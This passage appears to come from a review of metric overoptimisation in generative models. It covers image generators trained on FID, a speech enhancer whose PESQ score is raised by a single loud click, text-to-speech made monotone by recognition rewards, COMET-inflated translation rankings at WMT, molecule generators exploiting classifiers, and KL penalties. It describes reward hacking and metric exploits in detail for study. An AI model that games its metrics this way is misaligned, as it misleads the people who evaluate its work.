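| SigLIP2 | 31.03 | 26.02 | 40.11 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 33.92 |
| FDr6 | 13.70 | 10.81 | 17.67 |
| FID | 3.31 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Inception Score | 254.6 | 294.5 | 294.4 |

In the best run every measure improved, so training on FID made this generator better. But the Inception ratio fell by 76% while the average of the other five fell by only 20%, so FID greatly exaggerated the improvement. Larger versions of pMF and the related iMF generators show the same pattern.

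Training on FID can change which model ranks higher. After a longer run of this training, pMF-B had an FID of 0.77, much better than the 2.29 of pMF-H, a version eight times as large that had not been trained on FID. But pMF-H was well ahead on FDr6, with 6.87 against pMF-B's 10.66.

The outdated queue substantially worsened the results on MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP, whose ratios rose by 29% to 46%. Yet FID was still far better than before training, and the Inception Score matched the best run's. Someone who looked only at these two Inception metrics would have thought the run was good and only slightly worse than the best.

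A second family of generators, JiT, did worse by FDr6 even without an outdated queue.

| Generator | FID before | FID after | FDr6 before | FDr6 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

Training on FID also changed how these generators work. The original JiT builds a picture in 50 steps, which take 200 passes through the network, while the trained version does it in one step. When JiT-L was run in a single step before this training, it had an FID of 292 and an FDr6 of 215. Compared with that starting point, training on FID improved both scores enormously.

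The single step doesn't fully explain the result, however. When Yang and colleagues used three feature spaces together as the loss, the one-step JiT-B reached an FDr6 of 5.53, far better than the original with its 50 steps. The network was evidently capable of better pictures, but training on FID did too little to push it toward them.

The table can't show whether more training on FID does harm or merely fails to help. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares one JiT-B run after 50,000 and 75,000 training steps. The generator already produced images in a single step at both points, so the conversion can't explain the difference. From the first point to the second, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% and the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. This looks like overoptimisation in progress, although CLIP is only one other measure and is itself a proxy.

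Precision and recall, two common measures of fidelity and diversity, did not reveal the problem. After the longer training on FID, pMF-B and JiT-B both had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.67, close to the 0.75 and 0.66 of real validation images, but the FDr6 of JiT-B was more than twice that of pMF-B.

### Better scores from worse pictures

Gao and colleagues also froze pMF-B and looked for a single pattern of noise that would lower FID when added to every picture. The pattern they found cut FID from 3.31 to 2.56, which is lower than the 2.72 of pMF-L, a generator with more than three times as many parameters. The noise left visible speckle, and the pictures can't have improved, because each one is the original with noise added.

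In a more extreme stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The trained model had an Inception Score of 660, compared with 232 for real validation images, and its FID of 2.09 was better than that of the untouched pMF-H. But its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

The test is deliberately extreme and doesn't represent what happens at a normal learning rate. Yang and colleagues had also found a way to optimise the Inception Score in their early experiments, so optimising FID may not be the only cause of the ugly pictures. But FID improved even when the pictures looked poor, falling to between 0.9 and 2.1 in several of those early experiments.

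The Inception Score is an unreliable check for this problem. A score three times as high as that of photographs is suspicious, so the check would have caught the stress test. But it would have missed the outdated queue case, where the score was an unremarkable 294, and it might have raised a false alarm over a generator trained on SigLIP2 features, which scored 399 and produced better pictures than the original.

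### Why newer feature spaces gave better pictures

That SigLIP2 generator came from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on one feature space at a time. FDr6 overstates the improvement in these generators, because one of its six ratios is always measured in the space they were trained on. For the SigLIP2 generator, more than half of the improvement in FDr6 comes from the SigLIP2 ratio. The last column therefore leaves out the trained space and gives the fall in the average of the other five ratios.

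| Trained on | FID | FDr6 | Improvement in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.31 | 13.70 | – |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 20% |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 8.46 | 37% |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 32% |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 43% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 38% |

Training on any of the newer networks produced a better generator than training on Inception. The clearest example is ConvNeXt-v2, which halved FID and also beat training on Inception in all four remaining spaces. Training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 made FID worse, and SigLIP2 more than doubled it. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the generators trained on modern feature spaces produced objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID. They judged this themselves from the samples, because their preference study included only generators trained on several spaces at once.

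One likely reason is that training on Inception features had little room to improve the pictures. The Inception ratio for pMF-B started at 1.98, already close to the value of 1 for real photographs, and training lowered it to 0.48. Below 1, the generator matches the statistics of the training set more closely than fresh photographs do, but the loss keeps pulling it closer. In the SigLIP2 space the ratio started at 31 and fell only to 3.6, so the loss still measured a large difference between real and generated pictures when training ended.

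The features themselves probably matter too. A network can often name the animal in a photograph from fur, feathers and beaks, without checking how the parts fit together. Layout is more useful for filling in a missing part of a picture or matching the picture to a sentence. This explanation fits the two-headed dog, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it, and the networks also differ in size and training data.

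The worse FID may reflect a real loss of quality, because training on SigLIP2 doesn't penalize changes that SigLIP2 doesn't detect, and some of those changes could be visible. Training on one of the newer spaces can also inflate the score in that space. Training on MAE cut the MAE ratio by 92% and the average of the other ratios by 43%, so anyone who judged that generator by MAE alone would have overestimated its progress.

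### Rewards for single pictures and for whole sets

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* compares a sample-level reward with a distribution-level one on the same generator, SiT, which started with an FID of 8.30. The sample-level reward was ImageReward, a learned score of human preference, applied to prompts such as "an image of" followed by the category name. Training on ImageReward until it stopped rising raised FID to 34.26, and the pictures lost variety. Training on FID itself, by swapping small groups of pictures in and out of a larger set, lowered it to 5.77.

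The paper argues from this that distribution-level rewards are more robust and offer a way to avoid reward hacking. The reasoning holds for variety, because repetition worsens FID but does not lower a sample-level reward.

The results on other measures are also encouraging, and they agree with FID much better than they did for pMF-B. FID fell by 30%, and the Fréchet distance in DINOv2's feature space, which was not part of the reward, fell by 28%. Precision rose from 0.70 to 0.73. Variety fell slightly as measured by recall, from 0.75 to 0.73, but rose as measured by coverage, from 0.87 to 0.90.

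The difference may come more from SiT's starting point and the amount of training than from the kind of reward. At an FID of 8.30, SiT still had many faults that Inception could detect. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 2.12 for the same model with guidance, a standard technique that makes pictures follow their category more strongly. SiT also trained for only 450 steps, by reinforcement learning, whereas pMF-B followed the exact gradient of FID for roughly 60,000. An exploit that takes long to find, or that never appears in the generator's own samples, had little chance to emerge.

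After those 450 training steps, FID got worse again, rising to 6.04 by step 500. The paper attributes this to the generator adapting to the 50-step sampling used in training, whereas the final evaluation used 250 steps. But FID with 50 sampling steps began to worsen first, after about 100 training steps, while FID with 250 kept improving. If the generator had been adapting to 50-step sampling, one would expect FID with 250 steps to worsen first.

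A gain in FID may not carry over to other feature spaces, even when the optimisation is weak. The patch-ordering system of Erbach and colleagues can change only the order in which the generator fills in a picture, not the generator itself, so it has little scope for introducing artefacts. Training on their FID-based reward lowered FID by 32%, from 4.09 to 2.78, but the average ratio in the five spaces other than Inception fell by only 3%, from 13.69 to 13.28.

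The system receives the random noise from which the generator will make each patch. When it was given unrelated noise instead, FID went back to 4.09. The system apparently uses the noise to predict what each patch will look like, then picks orders that lead to pictures that improve FID. This is closer to selecting among the pictures the generator can already make than to improving its skill, and selecting by a flawed metric favours the metric's errors along with real quality. The pictures didn't get worse by the other measures, but most of the gain appeared only in measurements based on Inception.

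The comparison between the two rewards on SiT is biased toward FID, because FID is both one of the rewards and the metric used to compare them. The pictures clearly show a loss of variety under ImageReward, so a neutral metric would probably lead to the same conclusion, though the size of the gap is less certain. The FID run used no KL penalty to keep the generator near its starting point, and the paper reports no ImageReward run with such a penalty or with early stopping. Either might have preserved more of the variety.

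The stress test is the strongest evidence against the broader claim. FID and the Inception Score are both distribution-level metrics, and optimising Inception-based scores at a high learning rate produced some of the worst pictures in the study. A metric of this kind penalises repetition only when its features register it. Gao and colleagues found the same noise pattern in all the pictures, and it improved their FID.

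## Speech, translation and molecule generators checked by independent judges

Researchers detected the damage from training on FID mostly with other automatic measures. The evidence from speech and translation is stronger because people have listened to or read the output of systems optimised for the metric that scores them. The real test for molecules is a laboratory experiment, but so far researchers have used a second predictor instead.

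### A speech score that one click can raise

Speech enhancement removes background noise from a recording. Researchers usually score it with PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a telecommunications standard from 2001 that estimates how listeners would rate a recording. PESQ takes the processed recording and the clean original, matches their loudness, aligns them in time, converts them into a rough model of what the ear perceives and adds up the differences. A newer standard, POLQA, has officially replaced PESQ, but enhancement researchers kept using PESQ.

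*The PESQetarian* (de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training on PESQ by comparing two versions of one network design. One was trained to match the clean waveform, and the other to raise its score on a differentiable copy of PESQ.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Word errors by a speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.3% |
| Network trained on the waveform | 2.78 | 3.87 | 7.6% |
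| Network trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 8.5% |

A network trained to clean noisy speech using the speech-quality metric PESQ scored 3.82 on it, which would have counted as state of the art. But when ten audio experts rated ten recordings from each version, they rated the network's output lowest, below the original noisy recordings. The network had added high-pitched artefacts. Ten listeners is a small sample, but scores from POLQA, another speech-quality metric, are consistent with their ratings.

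The researchers then trained a third version to raise PESQ while distorting the recording as much as possible. It learned to put a very loud click at the start. They also tried this without a network, replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666. PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, a score that would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

The trick works because PESQ estimates loudness from the sum of the squared samples, and one huge value dominates that sum. If a click carries 99 times the energy of everything else, the program turns the speech and its noise down tenfold, and then badly underestimates the noise. The click itself doesn't lower the score, because later steps multiply each short stretch of sound by a curve that starts at zero, where the click sits. Estimating loudness from the 85th percentile of the squared samples makes the copy of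 PESQ practically immune to clicks, and its scores still correlate at 0.973 with real PESQ scores. This change doesn't fix the weakness behind the high-pitched artefacts.

In a last experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues directly adjusted the audio samples of six recordings. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. For some recordings, the real PESQ eventually began to drop while the score from its differentiable copy was still improving, so by then the optimiser was exploiting small differences between the two.

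The study is a demonstration, and the network that the experts ranked last had PESQ as its only training objective. The study also warns that the loopholes a network finds depend on its random starting values.

### Speech that is easy to transcribe

Since 2025 several groups have trained text-to-speech systems on recognition error. The system reads a text aloud, a speech recogniser transcribes the result, and the reward falls as the number of mistakes rises. The character error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the text. If the recogniser transcribes "the cat sat" as "the cat sit", the rate is one error in nine letters, or 11%.

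In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice using GRPO, with a reward that combined the character error rate with a likelihood term. They also trained the voice on human preferences using DPO, in three rounds of 200 new comparisons each. Then 27 listeners heard pairs of anonymous recordings and chose the one with the more natural pitch and flow. Their 596 votes gave each system an Elo rating.

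| Version | Character errors | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.90% | 1150 |
| Recognition error and likelihood | 2.20% | 754 |
| The same, plus similarity to the speaker's voice | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| Human preferences, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| Human preferences, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 396 points means that listeners would choose the original voice over the most accurate one about 91% of the time. Training had made the most accurate voice nearly monotone. A recogniser is supposed to produce the same transcript whatever the intonation, so the reward did not encourage varied intonation, and flat speech may well be easier to transcribe.

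Adding a reward for similarity to the speaker caused another problem, as the voice often continued after the text had ended. Listeners still rated it above the monotone version, but they had been asked only about pitch and flow, which the reward left out. If they had also judged whether the words were right, the more accurate monotone version would probably have lost by less.

Other systems have also produced monotone speech. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that training on character errors alone gave the lowest error rate, 0.783%, but made the speech flatter and less expressive. Training on a likelihood-based style reward alone produced repeated sounds at the ends of utterances. *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics* (2026) notes that a likelihood-based reward is likely to lead to silence and repetition, because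 both can be highly probable without conveying any content. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), the model exploited its reward by cutting the audio off early.

Recognition error has worked better as a reward in compression. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a program that compresses speech to 300 bits per second. Word errors fell from 4.64% to between 3.52% and 3.59%, depending on which of three recognisers supplied the reward, so the gain doesn't depend on the quirks of one recogniser. Automatic measures of sound quality and naturalness held steady. But all three recognisers may miss the same flaws, and none of these scores comes from a listening test. A compressor must also reproduce a real recording, including its intonation, so it may have less room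 to drift than a system that starts from text.

The metric can also penalise correct speech. A Japanese word often has several spellings, so a recogniser may write a correctly spoken word in different characters from the text. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) avoids this by comparing the recogniser's output and the text in kana, the script that spells out pronunciation. However, kana doesn't mark pitch, which distinguishes *hashi* (bridge) from *hashi* (chopsticks).

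### Choosing a translation by its score

Translation researchers often use a metric to pick one of several candidate translations from a model, without training the model on that metric. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the program scores each candidate against the others as if they were correct translations, and keeps the one with the highest average. Suppose the metric scores candidates A and B at 80 when compared with each other, A and C at 70, and B and C at 40. The averages are 75 for A, 60 for B and 55 for C, so the program outputs A.

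Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied how selecting translations with a metric affects later evaluation. They generated 20 candidates per text and selected among them with COMET or BLEURT, two neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation. They compared the results with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step. The English-to-Chinese scores below include COMETKiwi, a relative of COMET that needs no reference translation, and chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human one.

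| Method | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 |
| Best of 20 by COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 |
| Best of 20 by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 |

The COMET and BLEURT scores each rise clearly when that metric was used for selection and fall slightly when the other was used. The COMETKiwi score rises in both cases. The drop in chrF does not necessarily mean the translations got worse, because chrF is also lower for good translations that use different words from the reference.

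Switching to a related metric for evaluation removes only part of the inflation in the score. Suppose metrics A and B each measure quality plus an error they share and an error of their own, and all these parts are independent and have equal variance. If selecting outputs by A raises A's score by 3 points, then on average 1 point comes from quality, 1 from the shared error and 1 from A's own error. B's score rises by 2 points, twice the real improvement, even though B wasn't used in the selection. A large shared error is plausible for metrics such as COMET and BLEURT, which use similar networks trained on similar data.

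Pombal and colleagues found signs in individual translations that selecting by COMET inflates the COMET score. When the COMET-selected translation and the greedy one had the same chrF score, the selected one still scored almost 2 COMET points higher on average. Between ordinary systems, a gap of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. Selecting by BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but less. Human scores from a 2024 contest showed the same distortion. The distortion was concentrated in a minority of cases, since COMET and chrF still agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of translations.

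They then checked which metric best reproduced the human ranking of a contest system that had used COMET for selection. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, COMET scored 0.828, the related metrics xCOMET and MetricX scored 0.820 and 0.822, and chrF scored 0.596. Switching to a related metric therefore didn't improve agreement with the human ranking. chrF is truly different from COMET but agreed much less because it measures the quality of modern translations poorly, so a held-out metric has to be good as well as independent.

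The paper's own remedy, MINTADJUST, learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using translations that COMET didn't select. It then uses that prediction in place of the inflated score. Across all systems it also got 0.828. For comparisons among the strongest systems it got 0.685, a small gain over COMET's 0.678.

### Translation contests with human readers

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a contest that ranks systems first by automatic metrics and then by professional annotators. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs. It had selected its translations with COMET, which that ranking also used. Human judges put it in the winning group in eight pairs, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.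 The system was strong, but the metric had exaggerated its lead.

In 2025, reinforcement learning was suspected of raising a translation system's metric scores more than its quality. The system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, had been trained with GRPO, using as rewards xCOMET and GEMBA, which uses a language model to grade translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) lists it first in the automatic ranking for all but one of the human-evaluated language pairs. By average human score, it came between second and sixth in 13 of the 16 pairs and tied for first in only two. The table shows human scores out of 100 for some of the pairs in which it ranked first on the metrics.

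| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Kocmi and colleagues observe that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead. Metrics that score translations without a reference usually don't take the target language as an input, so fluent text in the wrong variety can score well. This probably explains the 3.2. Other systems made the same mistake, so training on metrics may not have caused it, but that training provided no signal to correct it.

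*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to re-rank their candidates, and said that human evaluation would supersede those scores. The organisers only tentatively blame the metrics used in training for Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall. Nobody published human scores for the system before and after that training, so the contest can't show whether the training made its translations better or worse. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best entry among those that kept to the contest's restrictions, winning that category in ten language pairs. WMT (2026) kept human evaluation for the following year's contest.

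### A second predictor for molecules

Drug designers use generators to propose molecules that might act on a chosen protein. Making and testing each molecule is slow, so a classifier trained on known molecules scores them by predicted activity. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, by Philipp Renz and colleagues (2019), highlights ways such generators can fail unnoticed. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, by Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), describes in detail the three classifiers that Renz and colleagues used in their optimisation test.

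Renz and colleagues split the known molecules into two halves. They trained the first classifier on one half and had the generator maximise that classifier's score. They trained the model control on the same half with a different random seed, and the data control on the other half. Each classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active.

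| Optimised classifier | Model control | Data control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The generator exploits one classifier's quirks |
| High | High | Low | It exploits quirks of the training half |
| High | High | High | The classifiers give no sign of exploitation |

During optimisation, the first score rose while both control scores levelled off much lower, and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting both kinds of bias. They suggested stopping once the control scores no longer rise, although this means withholding data that would have improved the main classifier.

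Langevin and colleagues objected that nobody had checked whether the classifiers agreed before optimisation. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants and scored them all. For the protein EGFR, molecules that the first classifier rated between 0.5 and 0.6, its highest scores, got less than 0.2 from the data control, even though no generator had optimised them. The EGFR data contained only 40 active compounds, about 20 for each half, so the two classifiers unsurprisingly learned different things. The gap during optimisation was no larger than expected from this initial disagreement.

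When they repeated the experiment with classifiers that agreed on ordinary molecules, the gap mostly disappeared. But they also changed the generators' starting molecules, so the better classifiers may not be the only reason.

The objection changes the explanation for the gap more than its practical result. Ordinary noise in the score can produce the gap even if the generator doesn't exploit unusual flaws, as in the pool of a thousand models. A chemist who makes the top-rated molecules will be disappointed either way. But the solution depends on the cause, because better data and classifiers would help against noise, while a generator that exploits unusual flaws might still find new ones.

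Agreement among classifiers did not guarantee useful molecules either. Even in the repaired experiment, one generator produced structures that no medicinal chemist would want, with repeated tetrazole rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds. All three classifiers predicted the same property from the same description of a molecule, and none predicted whether the molecule could be made.

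Metrics for whole sets of molecules also have flaws. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* describes Renz's AddCarbon model, which adds a carbon atom to molecules from the training set. It beat all but one baseline on the chemical counterpart of FID, and its molecules counted as novel because the novelty check excludes only exact copies of training molecules.

### Where people preferred the result

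Optimising a metric has also produced output that people like better. In an early case from 2017, Siqi Liu and colleagues trained an image-captioning model on a combination of SPICE, which checks whether a caption names the right objects and relations, and CIDEr, which rewards phrases that human captions share. Human raters strongly preferred its captions to those of the same model trained on likelihood. Training on SPICE alone produced long, repetitive captions, because grammar has little effect on the score.

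In translation, Pombal and colleagues cite several studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred MBR output to that of simpler decoding methods. Direct Quality Optimization, described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, instead trains the model using a learned estimate of translation quality, and human evaluation confirms the gains.

The evidence for Shin's preference-trained voice is weaker than the paper suggests. Its best round scored 40 Elo points above the original voice, but with 596 votes spread over nine systems, the standard error of such a difference is also roughly 40 points. The other two rounds scored below the original. Training on human preferences clearly did far less harm than training on recognition error, but the runs also differed in length. The recognition run used 1.6 million prompts and each preference round only 200 pairs, so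 a much shorter recognition run might have kept more of the intonation.

The successes and failures differ partly in what the metric covers. COMET was trained on people's ratings of whole translations, whereas a transcript leaves out much of what makes a voice pleasant to hear. But PESQ was also designed to predict listeners' ratings, and it failed worst, so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

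The other difference is that MBR can only choose among translations the model has already written, whereas the network trained on PESQ could change every sample of a recording. With 20 independent candidates, MBR can make a given translation at most 20 times as probable as before, which limits the KL divergence from the model's ordinary samples to ln 20, or about 3 nats. If the model would write an absurd translation once in a billion attempts, the chance that MBR chooses it stays below one in fifty million, however highly the metric scores it.

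Using the metric to filter training data gives it even less direct influence. Pombal and colleagues used COMETKiwi to pick 80,000 examples from 10 million existing translations, then trained a small model on them. The model scored 26.16 on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, compared with 21.70 when the examples were picked at random. Selecting finished translations with COMET had lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21.

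## Limiting how far training can move the model

A translation program that picks the best of 20 candidates can't produce output far from what its model would ordinarily write. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from where the last one ended. Developers who keep an imperfect metric as the reward can still limit how far the model moves by penalising it for moving away from the reference model, making smaller updates, stopping early, or returning now and then to ordinary supervised training.

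### The penalised objective

The most common restriction subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

E_P[r(x)] − β KL(P‖Q)

Here P is the trained model, Q is the reference model and β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best possible P is

P*(x) = Q(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any P, the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(P‖P*). A divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when P equals P*.

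Suppose a reference generator produces a sharp picture 20% of the time, a blurred one 79.9% of the time and a worthless glitch 0.1% of the time. The metric scores them 1, 0 and 3, respectively. The formula then gives the following models.

| β | Sharp | Blurred | Glitch | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 40% | 59% | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.13 |
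| 0.5 | 55% | 30% | 15% | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.5% | 93% | 2.86 | 6.28 |

The share of sharp pictures peaks at a β of almost exactly 0.5, but the average reward keeps rising as β falls, so choosing by reward alone would select the worst model in the table.

For a metric such as the RMM or FID, which scores a whole set of outputs, r(x) stands for one output's marginal contribution. That contribution changes as the model changes, so the formula describes the balance at which training would settle but can't be used to calculate it in advance.

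### Setting a price or a budget

SMART-R1 uses a fixed β. Pei and colleagues tried three values, starting from the same simulator each time and scoring the results on about 880 scenes.

| β | RMM | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.7734 | 1.398 m |
| 0.004 | 0.7732 | 1.439 m |
| 0.04 | 0.7740 | 1.422 m |
| 0.4 | 0.7724 | 1.422 m |

They conclude that a weak penalty lets the model forget what it learned by imitation, and that a strong one outweighs the reward. Both effects are plausible, but the scores are too close to show either. The largest gap between the three scores is 0.0016, and the standard error of a difference between two of them is between 0.0009 and 0.0033.

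The result for a penalty weight of 0.4 is also odd. By the formula, a rollout that scores 0.01 more than another would gain only 2.5% in relative probability at this weight, compared with 28% at 0.04 and a factor of 12 at 0.004, so the simulator should have barely changed. But its RMM ended below the starting value, and its minADE rose as much as it did at 0.04. Noise in the updates probably moved the model more than the reward did.

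The published loss estimates the divergence from the movements that the simulator sampled, then differentiates that estimate. Averaged over the samples, this gives the gradient of KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). The two nearly agree for small changes but differ greatly for rare exploits, because KL(Q‖P) mainly penalises a model for giving up what the reference model does, not for taking up something new. With β at 0.5, the glitch in the three-picture example would make up 82% of the output under KL(Q‖P), compared with 15% under KL(P‖Q).

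*RLFTSim* sets a target of 0.01 nats for the divergence instead of fixing the penalty weight β. An adaptive controller raises β when the measured divergence exceeds the target and lowers β when the divergence falls below it. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess a suitable β for a reward whose scale is unfamiliar.

However, the reference model in that experiment also moves. Every 500 steps, the training program mixes some of the current simulator into it. The mixing setting is 0.005, which normally means that half a per cent of the weights come from the current simulator. If each step uses eight scenes, one pass over the training data takes about 60,900 steps and updates the reference model 122 times. By the end, later versions of the simulator would account for about 46% of the reference model. The target therefore limits how quickly the simulator moves more than how far it ends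 up from its original state.

### Early stopping and small steps

*RLFTSim* also scored its simulator at several points during training, along with a copy trained by imitation with CAT-K.

| Passes over the training scenes | RMM reward (MLOO) | CAT-K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77692 | 0.77692 |
| 0.25 | 0.78137 | 0.78093 |
| 0.5 | 0.78183 | 0.78101 |
| 1 | 0.78166 | 0.78091 |
| 1.5 | 0.78113 | – |
| 2 | – | 0.78086 |
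| 5 | – | 0.77983 |

Both methods peaked after half a pass. The later drop of 0.0007 with MLOO is small but may be real, since the standard error of a paired difference on these 8,800 scenes could be as low as 0.0003.

This drop in the RMM on fresh scenes points to unstable updates or to overfitting of the training scenes. Exploitation of the metric would have raised it instead, and CAT-K, which has no reward to exploit, declined in the same way. A mismatch between training and testing could also contribute, because MLOO maximises the expected score of three rollouts while the table shows the score of 32.

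Stopping at the peak of the RMM therefore protects against a failing training run but not against exploitation of the metric. To prevent exploitation, the developer would have to stop when another measure of quality began to decline. *RLFTSim* doesn't give collision rates or displacement errors for each point in the table, so the model could have produced its best traffic before or after it reached its best score.

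A lower learning rate delays the damage from training, but it delays the improvement too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, without a penalty, a language model's KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the distance moved in each step is proportional to the learning rate, a rate ten times lower makes the divergence about a hundred times smaller after the same number of steps, much as stopping after a tenth of the steps would. The advantage of a low rate over stopping early is that noisy updates have more time to cancel out. *RLFTSim* chose a rate of 0.000003 from four between 0.000001 and 0.00003. At the other extreme, Yang and colleagues trained an image generator at 100 times their usual rate.

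### Returning to recorded driving

After reinforcement learning, Pei and colleagues trained their simulator with a second round of CAT-K. They reasoned that the reward pulls the simulator away from recorded driving and that more imitation would bring it back while keeping the gains from reinforcement learning.

| Training after basic imitation | RMM | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7725 | 1.434 m |
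| CAT-K | 0.7734 | 1.398 m |
| CAT-K twice | 0.7730 | 1.419 m |
| CAT-K, then the RMM reward | 0.7740 | 1.422 m |
| CAT-K, the RMM reward, CAT-K | 0.7746 | 1.419 m |

The fairest comparison is between the last row and CAT-K applied twice, since both include the same amount of imitation. The difference of 0.0016 favours the alternating sequence, but it was measured on the same 880 scenes and could still be noise. The final stage alone added 0.0006.

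The table also shows that minADE rose almost as much when a second round of CAT-K replaced reinforcement learning, so the rise during reinforcement learning is weaker evidence against the reward. Further training of either kind seems to raise minADE on this sample. The final stage lowered it by only 0.002 metres, so there is little sign that imitation repaired any damage from the reward. On the full test set, the complete sequence had a better minADE than CAT-K alone, 1.289 metres against 1.307.

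*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* tried a similar sequence on an image generator. It first fine-tuned the generator on its own samples with the best FID rewards, which lowered FID from 8.30 to 6.98 in 120 steps, and then applied reinforcement learning. The second stage brought no further gain, whereas reinforcement learning from the start reached 5.77. The paper suggests that the first stage may have overfitted. This doesn't contradict the traffic result, because fine-tuning a generator on its own best-scoring images still optimizes the metric, while CAT-K gets its corrections from recordings of real drivers, which contain information that the reward lacks.

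### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* supplied the best-known formulas for how quality rises and then falls as a model moves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the score from the fixed reward model that stood in for quality followed

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d (a − b d)

when a program simply picked the best of n answers by the proxy. The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. As the proxy reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, b shrank smoothly, so larger proxies tolerated more optimisation.

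The score peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, this is at ln d = a/b − 1. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, then d is e^1.5, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 20 nats, and the score there is 1.79. By 148 nats the score has fallen back to zero, where it started. For picking the best of n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, then d is 2, which corresponds to 4 nats. Reaching 4 nats takes about 147 answers, because the divergence for best of n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

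The curve for picking the best of n correctly predicted the scores for up to 60,000 answers, although the researchers chose its form from data with only up to 1,000. Finding the peak for a new metric still requires a separate measure of quality to fit a and b. A safe number of nats for one method is also a poor guide to the safe number for another, since reinforcement learning used far more divergence than selection did to reach the same quality.

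Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the quality the model reached at a given divergence. It made the model settle sooner, much as stopping training early would, and widened the gap between the proxy's score and the fixed model's. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences were used to measure quality, the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

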